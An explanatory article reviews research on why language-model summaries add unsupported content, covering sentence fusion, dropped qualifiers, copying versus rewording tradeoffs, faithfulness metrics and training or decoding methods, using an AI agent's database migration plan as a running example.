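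Shortening without rewording is common in prompt compression, where software shortens a text, often by deleting words, before a language model reads it. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several compression methods and found that all of them increased unsupported content in the model's output. Some errors arose because the cuts changed the meaning, and others because they removed information or left broken sentences.

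### Joining facts from several sentences

Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish compression, which shortens a single sentence, from fusion, which merges two or more sentences into one. To fuse two sentences, a program has to choose a piece of each, work out which expressions refer to the same thing, and find a construction that connects the pieces. A mistake along the way can attach the wrong subject, date or cause. Fusing two sentences of the database plan could produce this:

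> On Saturday night, the agent may delete customer records older than seven years.

The plan mentions Saturday night, the agent, the customer database and the old records, but Saturday night is when the migration happens. The plan doesn't give a time for the deletion or make clear that the agent would be the one to do it.

Lebanoff and colleagues had crowdworkers judge fused sentences from five programs that summarized CNN/DailyMail articles. The workers found 38.3 percent of them unfaithful, compared with 11.6 percent of the fused sentences in the human-written summaries. The result depended heavily on how the program had merged the sentences:

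| Method of merging | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Joining two pieces of similar length | 82.6% |
| Joining a longer piece and a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replacing a name, pronoun or description with one from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Anything else | 25.2% |

The last figure is probably too low. Workers saw two highlighted article sentences that software had matched to the summary by word overlap. In this category, these sentences usually did not cover the summary's content, so workers may have rejected some statements supported elsewhere in the article. The matching worked much better for the other three categories, where faithfulness still fell by almost 30 points as the merging became more complex.

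Fusion helps explain why programs that copy a lot make fewer errors. Only 6 percent of the pointer-generator's sentences merged material from several sentences, compared with 32 percent of the human-written ones, so the program rarely performed this difficult operation. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) adds that the usual training gives a summarizer no reward for fusing sentences correctly. Lebanoff and colleagues had workers judge only fused sentences, so it remains unclear how much riskier fusion is than compression. They cite earlier research that found errors in about 25 percent of the output of similar programs overall.

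### Lost qualifiers

Words such as "may", "unless" and "in this sample" are easy to cut because the sentence remains grammatical without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this in the most detail, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Ten language models wrote the summaries, four in use in early 2024 and six tested in March 2025.

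Two experts checked whether each text drew any of three kinds of broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or word like "many" to limit it; a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study; or a recommendation. In one case, the abstract reported that specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

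The table shows how often the newer models drew a broad conclusion from a medical abstract that contained none, as a share of 100 abstracts:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

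When given the plain request, the four older models turned a narrow conclusion into a broad one for 5 to 21.5 percent of the 200 abstracts. The newer models made the opposite change in only 2 to 5 percent of their summaries with that request, so the models broaden conclusions much more often than they narrow them.

These rates include changes in grammar, some of which are harmless. If an abstract reports that surgery "was associated" with less cancer and the summary changes this to "is associated", the change counts as a broader conclusion, though many readers would accept it. The share of summaries that would mislead someone is therefore probably lower than the rates in the table.

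Summaries can be short without this broadening. Short summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written by experts for a journal service, did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings makes models more likely to give confident, widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another cause, that models overestimate the credibility of unqualified general claims. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

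Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a similar loss in summaries of medical records. Their benchmark contains 9,184 mentions of conditions, each with the words that show how certain the condition is, such as "possible" or "no evidence of". Three language models summarized the records for clinicians. When a summary mentioned a condition, it kept the original level of certainty only 43 to 46 percent of the time. In about 40 percent of cases, the model dropped the qualifying words and presented the condition as definite. Software extracted the mentions, and reviewers found only 82 percent of a sample correct, so the exact rates are uncertain.

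The models could often identify the qualifiers that they failed to keep. When Du and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how certain a single statement was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 percent of the time. Instructions to preserve uncertain statements, rely only on the record and add no diagnoses raised the share of certainty levels that the summaries preserved to between 56 and 63 percent. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The two studies used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that an instruction should name the words to keep.

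Summarizers may also drop some qualifiers more often than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos mainly dropped conversational expressions of doubt and tended to keep formal ones.

### Filling gaps from background knowledge

A language model chooses each word partly from the source and partly from patterns it learned in training. Where the source lacks information or is unusual, the model can follow the learned patterns instead. Training on references like XSum's encourages this, but background knowledge can also interfere in models without such training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 2023 research in which models judged whether a premise implied a conclusion. Their answers could depend on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data, even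 when the premise did not support it.

The plan mentions only a backup check, but a summarizer with this tendency might write that the agent will "back up the customer database and then migrate it", because database migrations usually begin with a backup. A reviewer would have little reason to question such a routine step, and an automatic checker built on a language model might accept it for the same reason the summarizer added it.

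### Conclusions that no single passage contains

A summary can replace many passages with one conclusion. Suppose a plan has twelve steps, each of which names the database it changes, and a model summarizes it as "The agent changes only the test database." No single step contains this statement, so the model has to infer it from all twelve, and one exception makes it false. If the model read each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would misread at least one step about 11 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

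Words such as "all", "only" and "never" also imply that the plan is complete. If none of the twelve steps touches the live database, a summary can faithfully report that no step in the plan changes it. But "The agent will never change the live database" is unsupported, because the agent might do something that the plan doesn't list.

Conclusions of this kind are hard to check automatically. In tests by Mujahid and colleagues, automatic checkers scored each summary sentence against a few passages from the source and kept the highest score. This works when one passage supports the sentence, but not when the support is spread over twelve. The researchers estimated how general each sentence was by its average similarity in meaning to every source sentence. More general sentences got lower scores in summaries of legal judgments and science fiction stories, but many checkers gave them higher scores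 in answers based on several computer science papers, perhaps because the papers repeated the same claims. No human judged these summaries, so the lower scores could mean that general sentences contain more errors or that the checkers failed to find their support.

### The minimum length of a quotation-only summary

A quotation-only summary cannot draw a conclusion that the source doesn't contain, so it has to quote the passages behind it. It can therefore be no shorter than the shortest set of passages that carries its points. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, give a formula that captures this idea. They break a document into separate assertions, count the words needed to state each one, and sort the counts from smallest to largest, as R₁, R₂ and so on. The minimum length for conveying k of the assertions is then:

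> minimum length = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

For a quotation-only summary, R is the length of the shortest passage that contains the point, as long as no passage contains two points.

Suppose each of the twelve steps has 40 words, so the plan has 480. In eleven steps, an 8-word passage is enough to show that the step changes only the test database. Step 9 may also change the live database under some conditions, and the passage that explains this has 20 words. Quoting all twelve passages takes 11 × 8 + 20 = 108 words. A rewritten summary can cover the same steps in 17, although it leaves out the conditions:

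> Every step changes only the test database, except step 9, which may also change the live one.

The difference grows with the plan. Adding twelve more 40-word steps that change only the test database gives these lengths:

| | 12 steps (480 words) | 24 steps (960 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting every step | 108 words, compression ratio 4.4 | 204 words, compression ratio 4.7 |
| One rewritten sentence | 17 words, compression ratio 28 | 17 words, compression ratio 56 |

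A word limit makes the problem worse. If the summary of the twelve-step plan can have at most 90 words, the formula favors quoting the eleven short passages, which takes 88 words, and leaving out step 9, the one a reviewer most needs. Gong and colleagues count all points at the same level of detail equally, whereas a careful editor would quote step 9 first. But passages with conditions and exceptions tend to be long, so under a tight limit, keeping them leaves less room for other points.

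The minimum also depends on how the source is written. If the plan contained a sentence like the 17-word one, a summary could quote it. Human-written summaries often contain wording that the source lacks. In *Extractive Summarization*, Verma and Lee (2017) showed on standard test collections that this limits how closely an extractive summary can match them.

Reworded summaries have a minimum length too. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) uses information theory to derive the shortest length at which a summarizer can keep the average distortion below a chosen level. Distortion is any numerical measure of how much a summary differs from its source. In a toy example with four possible texts of four characters each, the best summaries have an average distortion of 0.75 when limited to one character, 0.25 when limited to two, and zero when limited to three.

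This theory explains why shorter summaries lose information, which is different from adding unsupported content. Leaving out the whole sentence about deleting backups would lose more information than leaving out only its condition, but only the version without the condition suggests that the agent may delete backups at any time. For real news articles, Arda and Yener measured distortion as the distance between numerical representations of the article and the summary, which doesn't test faithfulness either.

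### Do shorter summaries contain more errors?

Gong and colleagues had several language models summarize long passages at increasing lengths. Another model then answered questions about each passage from the summary alone. The extra length generally helped larger models more, and smaller ones gained little beyond about 500 words. For GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy sometimes fell as the summaries grew. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the summaries may have led to wrong answers, but they did not count such statements.

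Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that faithfulness declined toward the end of long summaries. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored the faithfulness of each part from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first part scored between 0.73 and 0.77 and the last between 0.58 and 0.69, depending on source length. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B did not. Toward the end of a summary, Llama relied more on the text it had already written, which may have made the summary less faithful to the source. Summarizing the source in chunks and merging the results nearly eliminated the decline.

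The longer summaries got worse as they went on, which would be surprising if shortening were the main cause of errors. The scoring may exaggerate this decline, because it compares each claim with one source sentence at a time and keeps the best score. A correct conclusion drawn from several sentences would therefore score poorly, and summaries often end with such conclusions. Human-written summaries did not show the same drop, which suggests that at least part of it is real.

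Neither study measured how much the summaries reworded their sources. A longer summary can keep more of the original phrasing, so changing the length may also change the amount of rewording.

Du and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of rewording and shortening. Their models summarized medical records for clinicians and also rewrote them in plain language for patients, which requires rewording but not shortening. The plain-language versions preserved the level of certainty for 34 to 39 percent of the conditions they mentioned, compared with 43 to 46 percent for the summaries. Rewording therefore seems to have caused more of these errors than shortening did. But the models also left out more conditions when writing for patients, and they may have dropped qualifiers to make the text simpler.

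Researchers have not yet clearly separated the effects of length and rewording. The Gigaword experiment by Ladhak and colleagues varied the amount of rewording at a nearly constant length. Another experiment would vary length and keep the amount of rewording constant. To test both effects together, one model could write long and short summaries of the same documents, each in a copied and a reworded version, and people could check every claim against the full source.

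## Can a summary be reworded and still be faithful?

An individual summary can be reworded and still be faithful. For example, "Should the backup test fail, the transfer halts" shares only three words with the database plan but is faithful to it. Building a summarizer that reliably rewords text faithfully is much harder. Researchers have proposed many methods and usually cite a higher faithfulness score as evidence that a method works.

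A higher faithfulness score alone is little evidence that a model has improved, because copying more also raises the score. In the Gigaword experiment by Ladhak and colleagues, the model trained on the third group of references was 7 points more faithful than the one trained on the second. A developer who switched from the second model to the third could report an improvement, even though the main change was that the summaries copied more of their words from the source.

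### Automatic scores and copying

Automatic checkers can make the problem worse. In the same experiment, three checkers (an entailment model, FactCC and DAE) gave higher scores to models that copied more. FactCC is a classifier trained to spot errors using source sentences altered by rule-based software. DAE breaks a summary sentence into grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and checks each against the source.

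The checkers could be right to favor these models, since people also found them more faithful. A better test of bias is to compare a checker's scores with human verdicts on the same programs. Dreyer and colleagues published both for five programs on CNN/DailyMail. All the numbers are percentages, and a low MINT score means heavy copying:

| Program | MINT | Faithful according to people | DAE | FactCC |
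|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 5.5 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| BERTSUM | 14.1 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| BART | 16.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| Bottom-Up | 17.2 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| FastRL | 18.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 86.8 |

People rated the pointer-generator and BART almost equally faithful, but FactCC scored the pointer-generator, which copies far more, nearly 15 points higher. FastRL reworded the most and still got FactCC's second-highest score, so copying doesn't explain all of FactCC's errors. DAE's scores were close to the human ratings for the pointer-generator and BART but about 10 points too low for BERTSUM.

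A program that uses a checker to choose its summaries can pick up the checker's bias. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which entailment models re-ranked candidate summaries. Even the best of these models increased the number of unfaithful summaries ranked first by 3 percent. The researchers attributed this partly to the models' reliance on matching words.

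### Effective faithfulness

Ladhak and colleagues use their tradeoff curve to compare each method with an ordinary model that copies just as much:

> effective faithfulness = the method's faithfulness − the curve's faithfulness at the same coverage

They applied this to two earlier methods for stopping a model from learning unsupported content from its references. The first, loss truncation, drops examples during training when their loss is high, which means that the model assigns the reference summary a low probability given the article. A reference that mentions a name missing from the article is hard to predict, so its loss is high. The second method keeps the examples but trains only on the words that DAE labels as supported.

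On Gigaword, the summaries from loss truncation had a coverage of 79.55 percent. This lies between the third model (73.64) and the fourth (86.94), at 5.91/13.30 = 0.44 of the distance. Faithfulness rises by 2.50 points between those two models, so the curve gives 86.67 + 0.44 × 2.50 ≈ 87.8 percent. Loss truncation scored 87.2, slightly below the curve. The same calculation for the other models gives:

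| Training method | Coverage | Faithful | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Only words that DAE supports | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |

Both methods improved on ordinary training by 3 to 4 points, and both copied more. One likely reason is that a faithful reference in fresh wording is also hard to predict, so loss truncation may discard good rewording along with invented details. DAE's preference for copied text could have a similar effect.

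Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such methods improve faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their Gigaword results suggest that extra copying accounts for little of loss truncation's 3.8-point gain. The curve rises only 0.6 points between the coverage of ordinary training and that of loss truncation. Ordinary training on all the data falls well below the curve, possibly because the low-coverage references contain unsupported content, and loss truncation brings the model almost up to it. Choosing references with higher coverage worked at least as well as loss truncation.

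The differences from the curve are small. On WikiHow, loss truncation was 0.9 points below the curve and the DAE method was 0.3 points above it. People judged only 200 summaries per model, so a gap of about one point could be chance. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly show that either method is better or worse than the curve.

A method could also appear to improve in this comparison by copying longer passages at the same coverage. Measuring density as well would reveal this. A developer can build the curve only for a collection whose reference summaries vary in how much they copy.

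### A weighted score

The combined score that Dreyer and colleagues proposed doesn't require training extra models:

> adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3

The adjustment changes which program ranks first on CNN/DailyMail. The pointer-generator has the highest human faithfulness score, but its adjusted score is 63.5, below BART's 66.4.

An obvious objection is that the weight of 2 is arbitrary. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance, and say they followed the common practice of giving the more important measure twice the weight, so one point of faithfulness is worth two points of MINT. A summarizer that copies everything and is always faithful scores 66.7, the same as one that rewords everything and is wrong half the time. Hardly anyone who had to act on the summaries would consider the two equally good.

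BART beats the pointer-generator for any weight on faithfulness below about 8.7, so that ranking doesn't depend much on the weight. Other rankings change more easily. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scores higher with the strictest penalty on copying than with no penalty when faithfulness counts twice, but lower (75.5 against 76.5) when it counts four times.

Effective faithfulness avoids this problem because it compares summarizers that copy the same amount. How much a summarizer should copy depends on what the summary is for, so neither effective faithfulness nor a fixed weight can determine it. Reporting faithfulness and copying as separate numbers lets readers decide how to weigh them.

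### Choosing among several drafts

Ladhak and colleagues also built a method they call a selector. Their four models each summarize the article, and a version of FactCC retrained on human verdicts scores the four summaries. The selector then picks the most reworded summary that scores above a threshold.

One WikiHow article explains how to describe the participants in a study. The loss truncation model wrote "Describe people who take part in your study", whose last seven words are in the article. The selector chose "Describe all participants thoroughly and with care", which uses far fewer of the article's words and keeps its advice to be thorough.

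A stricter threshold makes the selector more cautious, so it picks drafts that copy more. These are the results on Gigaword for four thresholds, along with those of an "oracle", which chooses drafts using the human verdicts themselves:

| Chosen by | Coverage | Faithful | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector, loosest threshold | 54.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% | +1.6 |
| Selector, main version | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
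| Selector, stricter threshold | 68.4% | 86.0% | 83.8% | +2.2 |
| Selector, strictest threshold | 79.9% | 88.0% | 87.9% | +0.1 |
| Oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |

The main version was slightly more faithful than the ordinary model, with 84.2 percent against 83.3, and copied much less. Randomly taking the second model's draft for 69 percent of the articles and the third model's for the rest would give the same coverage, 64.6 percent, but an expected faithfulness of 81.7 percent, exactly the curve's value. The selector therefore gains 2.5 points by judging each draft. The gain is modest and disappears at the strictest threshold, where the drafts copy so much that there are few errors left to avoid.

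The oracle does far better, scoring 98 percent. For each article, it picks the most faithful of the four models' drafts, or the most reworded of them if several are equally faithful. So for almost every article, at least one model produced a draft that people accepted, often one with many new words. These models can therefore write summaries that are both reworded and faithful.

Recognizing those drafts without human help is the difficult part. The selector covers only about 15 percent of the distance from the curve to the oracle. The 98 percent figure is probably too high, because the oracle benefits from the human judges' mistakes. Suppose all four drafts of an article are unfaithful, and the judges wrongly accept each one 10 percent of the time. The chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent, and the oracle would count that draft as faithful. Gigaword summaries are also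 only about eight words long. Four drafts of a long summary, with many statements in each, would be less likely to include one without errors.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, choose among drafts by checking how well they agree. A model writes 16 candidates and another 64 summaries to compare them with. Each candidate gets a score for how well the comparison summaries support it on average, a technique called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The idea is that an invented detail in one candidate is unlikely to appear in most of the other summaries. A checker also compares the candidate with the source, and the software puts both scores on a common scale before combining them:

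> final score = 0.75 × agreement with other summaries + 0.25 × consistency with the source

The agreement score doesn't use the source, so it can't reward copying directly. Choosing summaries by agreement alone still raised their average score on XSum from 16.9 to 26.2 under FIZZ, which does check against the source. This suggests that the method removes some invented details. But it can't catch an error that most of the summaries share, such as changing "may" to "will". It may also favor copying indirectly, because summaries that copy the same sentence agree with one another.

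Soetedjo and colleagues measured the length of the summaries but not how much they copied from the articles. They also asked people to rate the faithfulness of summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 with the combined score, 4.79 for BART's usual output and 4.74 with agreement alone. These differences are too small to show an improvement. BART copies heavily on CNN/DailyMail and makes few errors there, so a human test on XSum would have been more informative.

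### Looking ahead while writing

A summarizer can also check for errors before it has finished writing. In the method that Wan and colleagues call lookahead, the software takes each likely next word, completes the summary from there, and scores the completed version against the source. The score for the word is then:

> log probability of the summary so far + w × faithfulness score of the completed summary

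The weight w sets how much the faithfulness score counts. In one example, the most probable next word was "World", but it led to an unfaithful summary, so the software chose "British" instead.

People judged 200 summaries of XSum articles from each version. Lookahead raised the share without factual errors from 43.5 to 56.5 percent, a relative increase of 29.9 percent, while the MINT score fell by a relative 7.3 percent. Wan and colleagues point out that the increase is four times the decrease, but this comparison makes the tradeoff look better than it is because the two percentages have different starting points. The same BART model scored about 80 on MINT in tests by Dreyer and colleagues, so a 7.3 percent drop would be about 6 points. Faithfulness rose by 13 points, roughly twice as much.

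Some of those 13 points probably come from copying. The faithfulness score in the formula measures how similar the summary is to the source, so copied text scores well. When Dreyer and colleagues rewarded the same model for copying, its MINT score fell from 80.8 to 74.5 and its faithfulness rose by 6.4 points. If the same relationship holds here, copying would explain about half of the gain from lookahead. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different articles and asked the judges different questions.

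The other half seems to be a real improvement. Even the strongest reward for copying, which lowered the MINT score to 55.8, raised faithfulness by only 8.4 points. Lookahead raised it more, with much less copying. Nor did lookahead become more faithful by saying less, since people found its summaries the most informative of the five versions they compared.

Developers can also adjust how much lookahead favors copying. Wan and colleagues tried giving a quarter of the weight to MINT instead of similarity to the source. The resulting summaries contained more rewording than those from plain lookahead and were only slightly less faithful.

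Lookahead is slow because it discards most of the summaries it completes. It took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for the simplest generation method. Wan and colleagues therefore trained a new model on the summaries lookahead had produced, which took only 0.49 seconds per summary. In a related experiment, they used automatic checkers to choose the best of several drafts, trained a model on the chosen drafts, and repeated the process with the new model's drafts. The error rate measured by DAE fell from 58.8 percent in the first round to 45.9 percent in the fifth. They report no MINT scores for these models, but copying may well have increased from round to round because each model was trained on the drafts that scored highest on the automatic checks.

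### Training on errors and preferences

Recent training methods rely even more on automatic judgments. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarize news articles and chat conversations, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported phrases. In one conversation, Robert agrees to pick up balloons and asks for the store's address, but in one summary he provides it. Most of that summary was correct, so the researchers wanted the training to discourage only the wrong phrase.

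They compared three ways to use the marked summaries. Gradient ascent reverses normal training for the marked words, lowering log p, where p is the probability the model gives a word. Unlikelihood training raises log(1 − p) instead. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

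Gradient ascent helped slightly at a very low weight, but at higher weights the models could no longer write coherent text. A likely reason is that log p has no lower limit, so the training keeps lowering the probability of words that are already almost impossible. By contrast, log(1 − p) levels off as p approaches zero, and unlikelihood training stayed stable over a wide range of weights.

On the chat conversations, unlikelihood training raised the consistency rating of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5, and task vector negation raised it to 4.76. GPT-4o gave these ratings and had also marked the errors in the training data, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates as consistent. A separate checker, AlignScore, showed smaller gains, from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training and 0.928 with task vector negation. In the balloon example, the summary produced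 with task vector negation still wrongly said that Pam had given Robert the address and had asked for help with the cooking and cleaning.

Huang and colleagues don't report human judgments or how much the summaries copy from the source. A model penalized for unsupported phrases may learn to stay close to the source's wording, so these results don't show whether the method improves the tradeoff between faithfulness and abstractiveness.

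In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) have a model write two very similar summaries of the same text, then score both with two automatic checkers. They discard the pair if the checkers rank the summaries differently, which happened 27 to 37 percent of the time. They then train the model on the remaining pairs to make the higher-scoring summary more probable relative to the other one.

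On XSum, this raised BART's average AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6 out of 100. More recent models gained much less. Llama 3.2 3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 82.5 to 83.2.

BART's gain is large, but Ye and colleagues don't report how much the summaries copy, and there is good reason to suspect copying. One of the two checkers scores each summary sentence by its similarity to the closest source sentence, so a verbatim copy gets the highest score. The other is an entailment checker, and these also tend to give higher scores to summaries that share words with the source. The two summaries in a pair are too similar for one to copy much more than the other, but small preferences for copying could still add up over thousands of training pairs.

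The summaries may also have become more faithful by including less detail. When Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare summaries the models wrote before and after this training, it preferred the earlier ones in seven of eight sets of comparisons, mainly because they were more detailed. The researchers acknowledge that their models leave out details to reduce the risk of errors. In the database plan, "The agent will migrate the customer database" would be a safe summary of this kind, but a reviewer who read only that wouldn't know that the agent may delete old records. A faithfulness score therefore needs measures of both copying and how much content the summary keeps.

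### Selecting passages before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a program that selects short passages from the source and then writes its text from them, so the selected passages serve as support for the text. Its text was as good as or better than that of existing systems on standard measures. The supporting passages were also far shorter than those of earlier systems, which cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half. The shorter passages had little effect on the accuracy of the attributions.

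A program that works from selected passages has less room to use background knowledge, but it can still make a mistake when it rewords them. It could select "Records older than seven years may be deleted" and write that the agent will delete them. A reader who sees the passage next to the sentence can catch this error quickly. But if the program selects only "Records … may be deleted", the passage will seem to support a summary without the seven-year limit, and the reader has to go back to the plan to find what is missing.

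## Do current language models still show the tradeoff?

The experiments that established the tradeoff used programs trained on thousands of articles paired with reference summaries. Today people usually give a general language model a document and an instruction to summarize it. Noisy references matter less for these models because they don't learn to summarize from collections like XSum. The evidence on them still suggests that copying reduces errors, but it comes more from automatic checkers and less from human judges.

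Reference summaries can still influence a model's output when a developer puts a few of them in the prompt as examples. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with two. Some of the methods it tested produced less faithful summaries with the examples. The paper doesn't establish why, but the model may have imitated the looser style of the references.

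### How often current models add unsupported content

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported content, runs a public leaderboard that tests language models on summarization. In November 2025 it expanded the test set from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). Vectara instructs each model to use only the given passage, infer nothing and keep the summary under 20 percent of the passage's length. It then scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own detector and counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

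Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with 3.3 percent of its summaries flagged. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason at length before they answer, exceeded 10 percent. Rates were higher for long articles and technical ones. All of these rates are well below the 55 percent of sentences that people rejected when BART summarized XSum articles, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

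Vectara benefits if unsupported content looks like a serious problem, and it keeps the articles private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The detector's mistakes could also affect the ranking. It flagged only 3.3 percent of Flash-Lite's summaries, so its false alarms for that model can't exceed that share. But it could raise more false alarms for a model that rewords more, as some older checkers do. Vectara's announcement doesn't report how much each model copied, so the ranking doesn't show whether the models with high flag rates reworded more, made more mistakes or both.

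Summary length also affects a model's score, because the leaderboard counts flagged summaries rather than unsupported statements. If 1 percent of a model's sentences were unsupported and the detector caught every one, it would flag about 5 percent of five-sentence summaries and 14 percent of fifteen-sentence summaries.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, counted individual claims instead. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five collections that come with human-written summaries. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and looked for support. The table gives the average percentage of claims with support when the methods could consult only the source:

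| Collection | Human writers | Five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese fiction) | 84.3 | 78.0 | +6.3 |
| SciNews (research papers, for the public) | 68.9 | 74.1 | −5.2 |
| DiverseSumm (several news articles) | 81.6 | 75.1 | +6.5 |
| VISTA (academic talks) | 79.8 | 73.4 | +6.4 |
| EurLexSum (EU law) | 85.0 | 78.7 | +6.3 |

The methods behind these figures probably reject many claims that the source supports. Taken literally, the figures mean that more than a fifth of the models' claims lack support, which is hard to reconcile with Vectara's much lower rates for whole summaries. The methods also rejected 15 percent of the claims in the human-written summaries of EU law, and the writers are unlikely to have invented one claim in seven. Comparing the models with the human writers is more informative than the percentages, as long as the methods wrongly reject claims about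 equally often for both.

On SciNews, one of the five collections, the human writers scored lower than every model. They were explaining research to the public and often added background that the research paper left out. When Liu and colleagues let the checking methods search the web as well as the source, the human writers scored highest on SciNews too. A reader who wants to understand a discovery may prefer the human summary, but someone approving an agent's plan needs a summary that has been checked against the source.

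### Copying and errors across six models

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence on copying. It uses RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of language models' answers to questions based on supplied passages, in which annotators marked the words that the passages don't support. Long and colleagues computed the coverage and density of six models' answers to 839 questions. The models that copied more, in longer fragments, had fewer unsupported words.

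This pattern is weak evidence that copying prevents errors, because it compares different models, and a better model might copy more and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. BART and Bottom-Up, for example, reworded CNN/DailyMail articles almost equally but differed by 24 points in faithfulness. With only six models, one or two unusual ones could create or hide a pattern, and Long and colleagues show theirs in a plot without a correlation coefficient. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

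In question answering, the question determines which passages matter, and a single sentence often contains the answer, so copying that sentence is a natural way to respond. A summarizer has to decide what matters across the whole text and may need to state a conclusion that no single sentence contains.

### Prompting a model to copy

Long and colleagues then changed how much the same model copies, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. They used four models, from Mistral with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and wrote three prompting methods:

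- CP-Order has the model extract the source sentences relevant to the question and put them in a sensible order. The model adds nothing.
- CP-Link starts from the same kind of extracted sentences but lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between them, with an optional introduction and conclusion.
- CP-Refine has the model write an answer and then revise it in response to a reviewer, also a language model. The reviewer comments on copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. Revision continues for up to five rounds or until the answer reaches a copying score of 0.99.

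The copying score combines coverage and density:

> copying score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of (density^0.25 / 4) and 0.4

The second part reaches its maximum of 0.4 at a density of about 6.6, so longer quotations don't raise the score further. With the second part at its maximum, an answer still needs a coverage of at least 98 percent to score 0.99. Like coverage and density, the score doesn't measure meaning. For example, the summary "If the backup check fails, the migration will not stop" scores 0.94 although it reverses the meaning of the database plan, while the faithful summary "Should the backup test fail, the transfer halts" scores 0.45.

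The researchers compared these methods with two ordinary prompts. One tells the model to base its answer strictly on the text, and the other also asks for the numbers of the supporting sentences. The table averages the results over the four models and three sets of questions:

| Prompt | Faithful according to two checkers | Judge's rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the text | 73.2% | 1502 | 79.9 |
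| Use only the text and cite it | 73.5% | 1457 | 25.2 |
| CP-Order | 90.4% | 1545 | 37.9 |
| CP-Link | 84.6% | 1439 | 34.9 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9% | 1557 | 22.7 |

The checkers are MiniCheck, which works sentence by sentence, and AlignScore. The judge is another language model, Qwen3-32B, which compared pairs of answers for altered facts and false connections between facts. Its ratings work like chess ratings, with 1500 as the average. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to an older language model, GPT-2, and low values suggest fluent writing.

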